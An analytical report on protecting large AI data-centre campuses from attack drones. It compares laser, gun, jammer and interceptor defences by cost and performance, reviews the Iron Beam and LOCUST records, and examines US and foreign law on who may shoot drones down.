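In the first row, the laser does about three times as well as one Skynex cannon, but that result depends heavily on the assumed two-second switching time. If the laser needs eight seconds to check that one drone is falling, find the next and settle on its weak point, it does about as well as the cannon. Rafael has not published a switching time, which would be the most useful number for a site owner to ask for.

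Haze looks less damaging in this table than in the last one because the laser can still shoot drones down once they are close. But most of its kills in haze happen within 3 km, and a jet drone that loses control at an altitude of 300 metres can travel another kilometre before it hits the ground.

Defense Update reports that Lite Beam, Rafael's 10-kilowatt laser with a range of 3 km, can neutralise up to ten targets at once. One beam can heat only one spot, so the system probably tracks ten targets and fires at them in turn. In Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?*, Yehoshua Kalisky, a senior researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, says that Iron Beam can deal with only one target at a time.

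### The record from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, before Iron Beam was ready, Israeli laser prototypes shot down about 40 drones launched by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Israel's Ministry of Defense disclosed this only in May 2025, in *Scores of Enemy Threats Intercepted by High Power Lasers* (2025), which describes the prototypes as complementing "the more powerful Iron Beam system, currently under development". It mentions "outstanding interception rates" but gives no count of missed drones. Rafael published footage of one interception.

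In late 2024 Israel's Ministry of Defense signed a contract worth about 2 billion shekels (just over $500 million) to expand production of Iron Beam. The ministry's *Major Milestone in High-Power Laser Intercept System Development* (2025) quotes its director general, Eyal Zamir, as expecting the laser to enter service within a year. In September 2025, after several weeks of tests against rockets, mortar shells and aircraft, the ministry announced that Iron Beam was operational and that batteries would be deployed across the country within months.

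The military received the first system on 28 December 2025. Rafael's chairman, Yuval Steinitz, said the day marked the start of the era of high-energy laser defence, according to ASDNews' *Rafael Delivers 1st Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025).

The war began two months later. By 11 March, dozens of drones had crossed Israel's northern border, and Israeli forces had shot some of them down from helicopters or with assault rifles, Globes reported. The next day the military said it had not used Iron Beam in the war and that the laser was not ready for regular use, according to The Jerusalem Post. The military did not explain how this fitted with the earlier announcements.

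According to The Jerusalem Post, the air force gave a different explanation on 1 May, saying it had used the laser less because it needed 14 batteries to have a significant enough impact. A shortage of batteries would explain why a working laser made little difference, but not why the military had called it unready seven weeks earlier.

Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that Israel had rushed a version of Iron Beam to the UAE, along with Spectro, a surveillance system that could detect Shaheds up to 20 km away. One person briefed on the transfer said some of the equipment was still at the prototype stage, according to Ynetnews' *Israel rushes 'Iron Beam' laser defense system to UAE*. The report does not show whether the laser shot anything down. This deployment would be the most relevant test for a Gulf data centre, since the drones there were Shaheds and the air is often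 dusty.

The laser was still not operational in August. Zomer (2026) reported in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* that, according to a senior defence official, the military had received only one system and had not finished preparing it for use. Senior Rafael officials said it needed adjustments, though Steinitz had estimated earlier in the year that the process would take only several days. Zomer also reported that the ministry had not ordered any more units, which is hard to reconcile with the 2-billion-shekel contract, though perhaps most of that money paid for production lines.

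The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use* cites sources who said on 10 November that Israel was making strong progress in building more systems and would use lasers more widely by the end of the year. The ministry had already promised batteries "within the coming months" in September 2025, so an owner planning a defence should wait until the batteries appear.

### The few-dollar shot and the price of the system

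Published prices for an Iron Beam shot range from about $3.50 (Army Technology) to $5–10 (Globes). Electricity accounts for about five cents of that. Kalisky says the laser is 30% efficient, so a 100-kilowatt beam draws about 330 kilowatts, and a five-second shot uses a little under half a kilowatt-hour. The rest of the price must cover other running costs, such as wear. An interceptor from Iron Dome, Israel's main short-range missile defence, costs about $30,000, thousands of times as much as a laser shot.

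Each laser system, however, costs tens of millions of shekels, according to Globes, which could mean about $5 million to $23 million at four shekels to the dollar, the rate implied by the ministry's announcement. A system costing 50 million shekels, or $12.5 million, would have to replace about 420 Iron Dome interceptors to pay for itself. If the alternative were a Ukrainian interceptor drone at $3,700 per kill, the laser would have to destroy nearly 3,400 drones.

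Crew would add about $1 million a year if four people operate a battery, as with Skynex, because the owner would have to employ about 20 people at $50,000 each to staff it around the clock. Spreading $12.5 million over ten years adds another $1.25 million a year. Excluding maintenance, a site that faced one raid of 50 drones a year would therefore spend about $45,000 per drone, close to the price of a Shahed. With one such raid in ten years, it would spend $450,000 per drone.

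At 50 million shekels each, the 14 batteries would cost Israel about 700 million shekels ($175 million), or twice that if the price covers only one of a battery's two lasers. Globes reports that an effective layer of lasers along the northern border would cost billions of shekels more, which the government has not allocated. Zomer suggests that pressure on the defence budget may be one reason for the delay.

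### The dispute over range, weather and swarms

Rafael promotes Iron Beam mainly on the low cost of each shot. Its chief executive, Yoav Tourgeman, told Globes in 2025 that lasers gave the defender the economic advantage for the first time and that there was "no magazine to load". Steinitz promised interceptions for a few shekels and said the laser would also deal with rockets and missiles.

Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air and missile defence forces, accepts that a shot may cost no more than a can of cola, but he told Globes that the laser would need billions of shekels of investment and deployment along all the borders to be that effective. He called it an impressive breakthrough but said that people expected too much of it. He said it has a very short range, works only against drones, and is weakened by fog, cloud and dust storms.

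The two sides largely agree on the price of a shot but disagree about how often the laser will be able to fire, and so about the equipment cost per kill. The evidence so far favours Kochav on this point. Israel had paid for at least one complete system by December 2025, but the military did not use the laser against the dozens of drones that later crossed the border.

Kalisky agrees that Iron Beam struggles with bad weather and swarms, but he thinks research can overcome both problems. More power would shorten the time spent on each target, so the laser could move quickly from one drone to the next. He says the Americans are trying to raise the power of solid-state lasers like Israel's to 500 kilowatts.

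The model above supports him at long range. At 5 km in clear air, a 500-kilowatt laser would need to dwell on each drone for one second instead of five, and could destroy 20 drones a minute instead of nine. In haze it would destroy seven a minute instead of fewer than two. At 2 km, the dwell time is already about half a second, and the laser spends most of its time switching targets. More power would raise the rate there only from 24 to 28 a minute, so a faster mount and better software might help more. In fog, five times the power would still deliver only half a watt, too little to destroy a drone.

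A stronger beam also warms the air along its path, which bends the light outwards and widens the spot. This effect, called thermal blooming, probably makes the gain from extra power smaller than in the model. Kalisky notes that more power also produces more waste heat for the cooling system to remove.

Elbit expects to have a helicopter-mounted laser in service in 2027, according to Shephard Media's *Laser show*. It could fire from above low cloud and fog at drones hidden from a ground laser, but keeping a helicopter in the air every night would cost a site owner far more than the laser's electricity.

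### Ukraine's laser

On 25 November 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, the electronic warfare specialist who now advises Ukraine's president, announced that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk had shot down a jet-powered Geran while guarding a critical infrastructure site. Blysk has a reported power of 4 kilowatts and a range of up to 1 km, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian combat laser intercepts Russian jet-powered drone for first time*. Its maker, Carmine Sky, had announced on 19 November that the laser was helping to defend Kyiv, where cloud and fog had at first kept it from engaging drones.

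The drone in the footage was almost certainly a Geran-4, according to Cazalet (2026) in *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran*. Cazalet thinks Beskrestnov may be right to call the kill a world first for this type of drone, but notes that it was not the first claimed use of a laser weapon in Ukraine. A Ukrainian commander announced a laser weapon called Tryzub in December 2024 and said in February 2025 that lasers were already hitting some targets. The Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta claimed on 27 November that a Geran had destroyed the laser and its crew (Freedom Bunker, *Ukrainian Laser Downs Russian Jet Drone In 'World First'*, 2026). Beskrestnov's claim is better supported than the newspaper's because there is video to back it up.

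The kill is physically plausible. A jet drone flying straight at the laser at 500 km/h crosses the laser's 1 km range in about seven seconds, during which a 4-kilowatt beam can deliver at most 29 kilojoules. If burning through takes 10 kilojoules per square centimetre, that is enough for a hole 19 mm across. The beam would have to stay on the same spot for all seven seconds, leaving no time for a second drone.

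Beskrestnov said it was too early to talk about mass production and that lasers were protecting critical sites as part of tests. One kill is too few to establish a success rate, but the test is relevant to data centres because a company developed the laser under the state scheme that lets private firms run their own air defences.

### A campus or a border

A data-centre campus seems well suited to a laser because it already has plenty of power and cooling. Iron Beam would draw 330 kilowatts, or 0.3% of the supply of a 100-megawatt campus, and give off 230 kilowatts of waste heat, about as much as a couple of racks of AI servers.

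These advantages are small, because a laser fires only briefly. Running one continuously for 100 seconds, the time a Shahed takes to cover 5 km, uses about 9 kilowatt-hours. A fraction of an electric car's battery could supply that, and about 275 litres of water could absorb the heat by warming 20 degrees. Rafael already uses batteries recharged by compact generators, according to Defense Update. A site would need batteries too, since a hit or a fire crew can cut the mains power, as happened to Amazon in the UAE. Ample power would matter more with the 500-kilowatt lasers that Kalisky hopes for, which would draw about 1.7 megawatts each.

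A campus's small size helps much more. Israel's border with Lebanon is about 120 km long, and lasers with a useful range of 5 km would have to stand no more than 10 km apart to cover it without gaps. A single row would take at least 12 of them. The air force may have reasoned similarly in arriving at its 14 batteries, though it did not explain the number. On a given night, few drones would come within range of most of the batteries. At a campus, one or two batteries could cover the whole perimeter, and every drone aimed at the site would have to come within range.

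The attacker can also concentrate its drones on one site. In clear air, a battery with both lasers facing the raid might stop 48 slow drones or 18 jet-powered ones under the most favourable assumptions in the earlier table. A hundred drones arriving together would overwhelm it, and if they came from the far side of a 5 km campus, the lasers could fire only when the drones were almost over the fence.

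The campus's own heat could also interfere with the lasers. A 100-megawatt site releases nearly all of that power into the air as heat, and the plumes rising from its cooling units would create turbulence that spreads a laser beam. The lasers would work best at the fence, pointing outwards, or on towers upwind of the cooling plant. A beam that misses its target also continues for many kilometres, so aviation authorities would want a say in when the site could fire.

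Weather matters most, and it hampers a laser at a data centre as much as one on a border. Suppose the air is clear enough for lasers on 80% of nights. An enemy who watches the forecast can attack on one of the other nights, so even a laser that works perfectly in clear air would stop fewer than 80% of raids. The site would still need enough guns or interceptors to face a full raid in fog. Interceptor pilots also struggle in fog, so radar-directed guns make a better partner for a laser. Adding Iron Beam to such a defence would save shells on clear nights, but the owner could not safely buy fewer guns.

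## Who may fire: the US Army's border laser and private air defence

A data-centre owner who buys guns, interceptors or a laser also needs the right to fire them, which no such owner has in the United States. The federal agencies that have this right used it badly in February 2026. They fired a laser near the Mexican border without coordinating with the aviation authorities, who then closed the airspace over a city. Two weeks later they shot down one of the government's own drones.

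### El Paso and Fort Hancock

The laser was LOCUST, an anti-drone weapon from the American company AeroVironment. The army's vehicle-mounted version has 20 kilowatts of power, a fifth of Iron Beam's. In February the Pentagon lent one to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose staff fired it at an unidentified target near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, Texas, according to C4ISRNET (2026). A source quoted in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) said the target was a balloon.

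CBP had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, a person familiar with the events told The Texas Tribune (2026). The FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso on 11 February. It lifted the closure the same day, after more than seven hours, according to AVweb. By then airlines had cancelled flights in a city of nearly 700,000 people. The Trump administration blamed the closure on an incursion by drug cartels' drones, but ABC's sources described a dispute between agencies about the laser.

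The second incident happened near Fort Hancock, about 80 km southeast of El Paso. Soldiers used the laser on a "seemingly threatening" drone that turned out to belong to CBP, and the FAA closed more airspace. Funk and Toropin (2026), for the Associated Press, date the shooting to 26 February, while Reuters (2026) dates it to the 25th. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both incidents. In a joint statement quoted in OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), the government said the agencies were "working together in an unprecedented fashion".

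Neither mistake was a fault in the laser. A call to the FAA might have prevented the first closure, and a shared list of government flights might have saved the CBP drone. A private laser crew would know even less about who else was flying nearby.

### The test on an airliner

In March the FAA and the Pentagon's counter-drone task force tested LOCUST at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired the laser at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds from the weapon's maximum effective range. A task force spokesperson said the beam caused no structural damage. The testers also concluded that LOCUST's automatic checks reliably stop it from firing in unsafe conditions. These include checks that the system has locked on to a target and is pointing away from protected zones, and a single failed check blocks the shot. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that the laser did "not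 pose undue risk to passenger aircraft".

The published result covers the aircraft's structure, but a beam too weak to damage aluminium can still injure a pilot's eyes. The laser's safety therefore also depends on the protected zones and on the FAA knowing when the crew will fire.

The test should also worry data-centre owners. If eight seconds of the beam at maximum range leave an airliner's skin sound, the laser may need much longer, or a much closer target, to bring down a 200 kg Shahed. The drone's composite wing is weaker than a fuselage but much sturdier than a quadcopter's plastic propeller.

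C4ISRNET noted that the April agreement did not appear to settle who has the final say on a shot when the military, CBP and the FAA all have authority in the same place. On 9 November five federal departments signed a further memorandum on testing and using counter-drone weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The FAA will review each proposed system quickly and can restrict airspace if it thinks a system is unsafe. The departments did not publish the memorandum, so outsiders cannot tell whether it settles who has the final say.

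### Eleven drones in ten days

The army began using the laser regularly on 25 August in the Rio Grande Valley, at the southern tip of Texas. It brought down three drones in the first two days and 11 over ten days, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Officials told CBS that the number of drones probing that part of the border had fallen by roughly 75%, but acknowledged that the cartels might have moved to other routes. The comparison covers less than two weeks, and without a count of failed shots, the laser's success rate is unknown.

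The laser may well have caused part of the drop. Colonel Robert Felicio, whose brigade operates it, said that his soldiers sometimes see the same drones repeatedly. A jammed drone flies home and can be used again, whereas destroying it prevents all its later flights, so 11 kills could prevent many more than 11 sightings. But an attack drone aimed at a data centre makes only one flight, and whoever launches it expects to lose it. The border results show that the laser can hit drones, and give no reason to expect it to deter a raid.

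The targets were also much easier. The cartels mostly fly small quadcopters, and CBS watched the laser bring down a similar drone over an empty field. The recovered drone had a damaged propeller and had lost its battery. Soldiers aimed the laser with a video-game controller and a screen, which works against one drone at a time.

### The army's order and its price

On 2 September AeroVironment announced a $464.8 million contract to supply the army with a 30-kilowatt version, LOCUST X3. Laser Wars, a newsletter on laser weapons, reports that the army will receive 26 over five years, which comes to $17.9 million each, including support and training. In its budget request for fiscal 2027 the army put the price at $17.4 million, and CBS, citing Laser Wars, gives a range of $17.4 million to $25 million. AeroVironment says a shot costs about $3.

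The X3 is meant for drones in the Pentagon's Groups 1 to 3, according to Unmanned Airspace's *AeroVironment wins USD464.8 million Army contract for LOCUST counter-UAS laser*. Group 3 includes drones of up to about 600 kg that fly below about 460 km/h. Those limits include a piston-engined Shahed but not a Geran-4 at full speed.

Laser Wars also reports the firing rates that the army requires. The last column multiplies the laser's power by the length of each shot.

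| Situation | Shots per minute | Length of each shot | Energy in each shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many targets | 30 | 1 s | 30 kJ |
| Few targets | 6 | 9 s | 270 kJ |
| Hard targets | 3 | 17 s | 510 kJ |

If burning through takes 10 kilojoules per square centimetre, as estimated earlier for Iron Beam, a one-second shot can make a hole at most 2 cm across, even if the air absorbs none of the light. That is enough to ruin a quadcopter. A Shahed would probably need one of the longer shots, so a laser that meets the requirement could stop three to six Shaheds a minute.

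After a minute at full power, it may need up to four minutes to recharge. A Shahed flies 12 km in that time. One unit, costing at least $17.4 million, might therefore stop no more than half a dozen drones that arrive together. A campus with large batteries and its own cooling water could perhaps shorten the pause, but the army's requirement gives reason to doubt claims that lasers have an unlimited magazine.

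### What American law forbids

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so anyone who shoots one down risks prosecution for destroying an aircraft, a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Other laws cover methods short of shooting a drone down. The table is based on Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) and on the list of statutes in the federal rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile (2026), that now exempts the police from most of them.

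| Action against a drone | Main federal laws in the way |
|---|---|
| Shooting it down or damaging it | 18 U.S.C. § 32 (destruction of aircraft) |
| Taking control of it | 49 U.S.C. § 46502 (aircraft piracy); 18 U.S.C. § 1030 (computer fraud) |
| Jamming its radio link | 47 U.S.C. § 333 (interference with licensed radio) |
| Spoofing its satellite navigation | 18 U.S.C. § 1367 (interference with satellites); 47 U.S.C. § 333 |
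| Intercepting its radio signals | 18 U.S.C. chapters 119 and 206 (wiretapping and the tracing of communications) |

A data-centre owner is not exempt from any of these. An owner who shot down a drone carrying a warhead as it dived at the building might plead self-defence, but could not be sure beforehand that a court would accept the plea.

The federal rule lets anyone use radar, cameras, infrared sensors and microphones to watch for drones, although a radar that transmits may need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It is unclear whether site owners may use receivers that pick up a drone's radio signals, because the rule does not list them. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, warn that this could discourage owners from using a common method of detection.

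The same letter points to a contradiction between the FAA and the Justice Department. In May 2026 the FAA proposed a rule that would let owners of some fixed sites apply for a ban on drone flights nearby. Applicants would have to be able to receive Remote ID, the identification signal that law-abiding drones broadcast. But the Justice Department has not made clear which radio signals owners may listen to.

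This dispute matters less than it seems for defence against Shaheds, because a drone that follows a preloaded route broadcasts no identification and may transmit nothing at all. Radar and microphones are better sensors for such drones. Radio receivers would help against the newer Gerans, which carry modems. A flight ban would give police a reason to treat a drone near the campus as suspicious, but would not stop an attacker.

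### What the police and federal agencies may do

Until December 2025 only a few federal agencies could act against drones. Congress then passed the SAFER SKIES Act as sections 8601 to 8607 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 (Public Law 119-60). It amended 6 U.S.C. § 124n to let state and local police and prison officers detect, seize or destroy drones that pose a credible threat to people, facilities or critical infrastructure. The Justice and Homeland Security departments issued the detailed rule, 6 CFR part 124, in July 2026. The police powers end on 31 December 2031, according to the FCC (2026).

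| Who | Detect | Jam or take control | Shoot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Radar, cameras, microphones | No | No |
| State and local police | Yes, after online training | Yes, after certification, with approved equipment and FCC permission | Yes, after certification, with approved equipment |
| Justice and Homeland Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defense and Energy | At sites within their own powers | At sites within their own powers | At sites within their own powers |

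The police may protect a data centre if a senior officer decides that it falls within the law's broad categories, but they must meet many conditions. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that an agency must give notice at least 30 days before an operation and file a plan at least a week before. It must also tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on a weapon. An agency or officer who knowingly skips such steps can be fined up to $100,000. A site that needs constant protection can have a standing plan for up to a year.

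Under the rule, the officer who fires must also hold a federal certificate for that type of weapon and a commercial drone pilot's licence. Contractors do not qualify, so the owner cannot have its own security guards certified. Certification takes two weeks at an FBI school in Alabama, which had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July. Keeping one certified officer at a post around the clock takes about five people, so those 61 could have staffed about 12 posts nationwide. Crenshaw and Roberti want the government to open more schools.

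An officer must also hold fire if they judge that shooting would create more danger than the drone does, including from falling debris. That is sensible for a camera drone over a stadium, but with a Shahed approaching a campus beside a housing estate, the officer would have a minute or two to make that judgement.

The Justice and Homeland Security departments have had counter-drone powers since 2018. The new act extends them beyond designated sites to cases where action is needed to enforce the law or protect the public, so their officers could defend a data centre. These powers expire on 30 September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape*. The Defense Department's powers come from 10 U.S.C. § 130i, which the same defence act clarified. The Energy Department has separate powers for nuclear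 sites, which now include "reasonable force", according to Unmanned Airspace. Neither department has a general duty to guard commercial buildings.

Jamming needs the FCC's permission as well. On 2 July the FCC gave qualifying police agencies a 180-day licence to transmit, which would run out at the end of December unless renewed. It also ruled that section 333 does not stop police from jamming under the new act. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, argues that Congress never exempted the police from section 333 and wants at least a monitored pilot programme before police start jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026).

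The FCC's ruling also covers private parties who act on behalf of an authorised federal agency. If a federal agency decided to protect a data centre campus, the owner might therefore be able to host a jammer run by a contractor. The ruling deals only with section 333, though, and gives no legal protection for shooting at drones.

The act gives no such powers to infrastructure owners. An earlier legislative proposal published by the NCSL (2023), the association of state legislatures, would have given owners of airports and critical infrastructure a limited role, with a written policy and equipment from a federal list.

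### Company air defence in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine already lets companies form air-defence groups under a state scheme, and Carmine Sky developed its Blysk laser as part of that scheme. The equipment is cheap by Western standards. A cost of $500,000, near the top of Delo.ua's estimate for one large industrial site, is less than a thirtieth of the price of a LOCUST.

American regulators could not simply copy the arrangement. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia invaded in 2022, so a company crew that fires at an unknown aircraft at night is very unlikely to hit an airliner. A mistake would mainly endanger Ukraine's own military aircraft and interceptors. Ukraine also has a national sensor network and a large supply of interceptors and people who know how to fly them.

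Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the cybersecurity company Positive Technologies, told the Russian state news service Vesti in October that Russia had only just relaxed a ban on private firms buying and using air defence technology. He said that these firms had no specialists who could run air defence, so they would have to train people and work out procedures from scratch. He expected data centres to add jammers and other anti-drone weapons to the cages they were already fitting, but thought that missiles would remain a job for the state.

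Sberbank's permission to repel drones at Balakovo was an early exception, but drones still damaged the site. A shortage of trained people now probably limits Russian companies more than the law does. A bank can buy a machine gun or a jammer in a few weeks, if the state allows it. Finding a crew that can hit a Shahed at night takes longer, and the army wants the same people.

### Impact Drones' subscription

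Impact Drones, a start-up in San Francisco, proposes to defend data centres without an on-site crew. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes a system that keeps interceptor drones in sealed containers on the customer's land. When sensors identify a hostile drone, an interceptor launches automatically through the lid and steers by camera, so it does not need satellite navigation. The company plans a four-rotor model, Hunter, for slow, low-flying targets and a jet-powered model, Sable, for fast ones. It hoped to begin trial deliveries in the third quarter of 2026.

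Customers would pay a subscription that covers the hardware, replacement interceptors and monitoring. The company has not published the price. In its profile on the website of its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator (2026), it says only that its interceptors cost less than the drones they stop, which it prices at $30,000. The profile lists two employees and more than $180 million in signed letters of intent, which usually do not oblige the signer to buy. The company also cites the success of interceptors over Ukraine, but other manufacturers made those.

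The strongest argument for a subscription is that it could save labour. Keeping 50 interceptor pilots on duty around the clock, as in the earlier example of 100 Shaheds, would cost about $12.5 million a year in wages. The 150 interceptors would cost at most $30,000 each, or $4.5 million in total, and the owner would have to replace them only after a raid. A subscription could also spread the cost of monitoring across many customers. But it depends on automation that Ukrainian crews were still supervising by hand in 2026.

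American law blocks the product at home because ramming a drone counts as destroying an aircraft, and neither the customer nor the company has an exemption. Selling it to the police would not solve the problem, because the rule requires a certified officer to judge the threat in real time and personally give the command, whereas the product launches by itself. *GBAD*, a discussion on a Canadian military forum, quotes a report that the company will start overseas while American law evolves.

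Foreign customers would still need their government's permission to fire, and the company would probably need an American export licence. The UAE is an obvious potential customer, since it is reportedly considering interceptors for its redesigned AI campus. The contract would also have to settle who pays if an interceptor hits a light aircraft or drops a live warhead on a neighbour, and insurers will want that settled before the first launch. If the system chose the target, the customer could blame the company's software, and the company could blame the customer's sensors.

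### Speed, money and mistakes

The best argument for letting owners fire is that getting permission takes time. If a radar detects a jet-powered drone 20 km away, flying at 500 km/h, and the crew has to wait two minutes for an official's permission, the drone would be 3.3 km away and the crew would have 24 seconds left. A slow Shahed would still be 14 km away after the same wait, but the crew may lose one of its three chances to intercept it.

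Public funding for this defence is also limited. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force set aside $158 million in 2026 to defend the country's "highest-priority defense critical infrastructure", according to C4ISRNET. That would buy nine LOCUST lasers. Local police have far less money, and Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* notes that the department answering a call from a huge data centre may have only a handful of officers. The owner of a $30 billion AI cluster could pay for its own defence many times over, and has more reason to do so than the Pentagon or the police.

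The main argument for state control is the risk of mistakes, which are far more common in peacetime because nearly everything in the sky is harmless. If ten harmless aircraft or drones passed near a campus each day and its system wrongly classified one in 1,000 of them as hostile, it would fire at about four a year. If the site faced a real raid once in ten years, the system would fire at about 36 harmless aircraft or drones for every raid. A person who caught 95% of those errors would cut the number to about two, which is still too many if one of them is a helicopter with people on board.

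The agencies in El Paso had legal authority, military equipment and official channels to each other, and still got it wrong. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress let more law enforcement agencies to down rogue drones* that the incident came two months after Congress had widened the list of those allowed to bring down drones, and that it raised questions about the government's ability to deal with them. Adding hundreds of companies, each with its own radar and its own view of what is hostile, would multiply the gaps in coordination.

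The risk of escalation is a weaker objection. A government may not want a company's guards to decide whether to shoot at another state's aircraft, and weapons at a data centre might help an enemy present it as a military target. But Iran and Russia both justified attacks on data centres by the military work supposedly done there, without needing weapons on site as a reason. Once armed drones are on their way, shooting them down is unlikely to make the conflict worse. The risk is greater before a war, when a company might shoot down a foreign surveillance drone that its government would have chosen to ignore.

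These arguments concern different parts of the job, so owners and the state could divide it. The owner could pay for the radar, the weapons and the staff who maintain them, and share its sensor data with the military. A state officer would keep the authority to fire and could cover several sites over secure links. In an emergency the government could close the airspace around a campus to all aircraft and authorise the crew in advance to shoot at anything that entered. The crew would then be far less likely to hit an innocent aircraft and would not have to wait for permission.

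The Gulf is the hardest place to make this work because it has faced hundreds of attack drones in a few days and has some of the world's busiest airports. A state there can't keep its airspace closed for years as Ukraine has, and it can't rely on American peacetime rules. Before buying anything, a data centre owner in Abu Dhabi or Bahrain would need to agree with the air force on who can close the airspace over the campus and how fast.

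## The weapons compared: what defending one large campus would cost

The table compares the weapons, assuming that a government has settled who may fire them and that the owner of a large campus can buy any on the market. The cost per kill excludes equipment and crews, which are listed under fixed cost.

| Weapon | Fixed cost | Cost per kill | Range | Targets per minute | Weather | Record against Shahed-sized drones |
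|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-directed cannon (Skynex) | $79 million a battery | $4,600–20,000 | 4 km | 6 per gun | Can fire in fog | About 35 Shaheds by one battery |
| Machine-gun turret (Sky Sentinel) | $150,000 each, plus a radar | Unknown | 1.5 km | 6 per gun | Camera fails in fog | At least six drones |
| Interceptor drones | Up to $500,000 a site, plus pilots | $3,700–10,500 | 20–30 km | Under 1 per pilot | Fog, wind and cold all hurt | Many thousands |
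| Jammers (32 Lima stations) | $2.2 million | About $1,300, by the maker's count | About 9 km against newer antennas | All within reach | Little effect | Thousands claimed, count disputed |
| Microwave weapon (Leonidas) | About $22 million each | Almost nothing | Perhaps 2 km | Dozens, if bunched | No published data | None |
| Iron Beam laser | $5–23 million each | $3.50–10 | 5 km in practice | 9 at 5 km in clear air | Fog stops it | None confirmed; prototypes hit about 40 drones of unstated size |
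| LOCUST X3 laser | $17–25 million each | $3 | Unknown | 3–6 | Rain and vapour weaken it | None; earlier version hit small quadcopters |

For every weapon whose cost per kill is known, a kill costs less than a $50,000 Shahed. Most of the money goes on having the weapons ready to fire. They all depend on a radar that finds the drone early enough, so a site that buys three kinds of weapon but only one radar has a single point of failure.

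A gun is limited by how long the drone stays within range, a laser by the weather, and a jammer by the enemy's antennas. Interceptors reach much farther than guns. UNITED24 Media's *What Is Ukraine's Interceptor, One of the World's Most In-Demand Drones* reports a 20 km radius for the new Zerov-8. However, each pilot can chase only one drone at a time.

Only guns and interceptor drones have a solid record against Shaheds, so a cautious owner would rely mainly on those two. Jammers are cheap enough to add, but the defence shouldn't depend on them. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air-power think tank, recommends a similar mix of sensors, guns, missiles, interceptors and electronic warfare for air bases, backed by nets, decoys and dispersal. It concludes that point defence is "necessary but insufficient" against small drones and calls for the air force to attack drone factories and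 launch sites as well, which no data centre owner can do.

### A one-gigawatt campus and its defences

Young Liu, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, says AI data centres built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips will cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

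The planned Abu Dhabi campus would fit 5 gigawatts into 26 square kilometres. At that density, one gigawatt would take up a square about 2.3 km on a side, which is small enough for guns at all four corners to support each other. They could not do so on a site 5 km across.

The defence below has 50 interceptor pilots on duty and two Skynex batteries, with two guns at each corner.

| Item | Purchase | Crew and upkeep per year |
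|---|---|---|
| Six radars, plus cameras, microphones and a command post | $20 million | $3.5 million |
| 50 pilot stations and 500 interceptor drones | $10 million | $13 million |
| Two Skynex batteries | $157 million | $9.9 million |
| **Total** | **$187 million** | **$26.4 million** |
| Optional Iron Beam battery with two lasers | $25 million | $2.3 million |

Some of these numbers are more certain than others. The Skynex price is what Romania agreed to pay, €68 million per system, converted at about $1.16 to the euro. Italy ordered its first system for €73 million, according to Janes. A Ukrainian air defence coordinator quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's autumn rains are dampening Kyiv's air defense* (2025) said a radar of the kind the site needs costs about $1 million, and Ukrainian equivalents closer to $120,000.

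The remaining prices are assumptions, because buyers rarely publish what support equipment costs. They include $14 million for the rest of the sensors and the command post, $100,000 for each pilot station, and yearly upkeep at 5% of the purchase price. The interceptors cost $10,000 each, the most an investor expected to pay for a jet-powered one. The site employs 340 people at $50,000 a year each, with five people needed to fill each post around the clock. Doubling their pay would add $17 million a year.

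With the purchase spread over ten years, the defence costs about $45 million a year before anyone attacks, which is modest next to what armies pay for missiles. Romania's first contract for the Israeli SPYDER system was worth $660 million and covered an integrated system, four smaller ones and training equipment (Fiorenza, 2026, *Romania orders SPYDER SHORAD-VSHORAD systems*).

### Raids of 20, 100 and 300 drones

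In the worst case, the drones all arrive together from one side. Radar detects them 20 km from the middle of the campus. The pilots need a minute to launch, then 30 seconds after each attempt to launch again. The interceptors fly at 370 km/h, the reported top speed of a model built to catch jets (Rozouvan 2026, *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV*). Against Shaheds flying at 180 km/h, each pilot gets two attempts, about 11 km and 7 km from the middle of the campus. The guns take over at 5 km.

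Each interceptor has a 68% chance of a kill. The eight guns have time for 40 bursts in total, half of which succeed. The table's first column of leakers uses the simple formula, which assumes two interceptors and two bursts for every drone. The second column accounts for how many shots the pilots and guns have time to take.

| Drones in the raid | Leakers, simple formula | Leakers, with limited time | Defender's ammunition | Attacker's drones, at $50,000 each |
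|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | About 0 | $0.3 million | $1 million |
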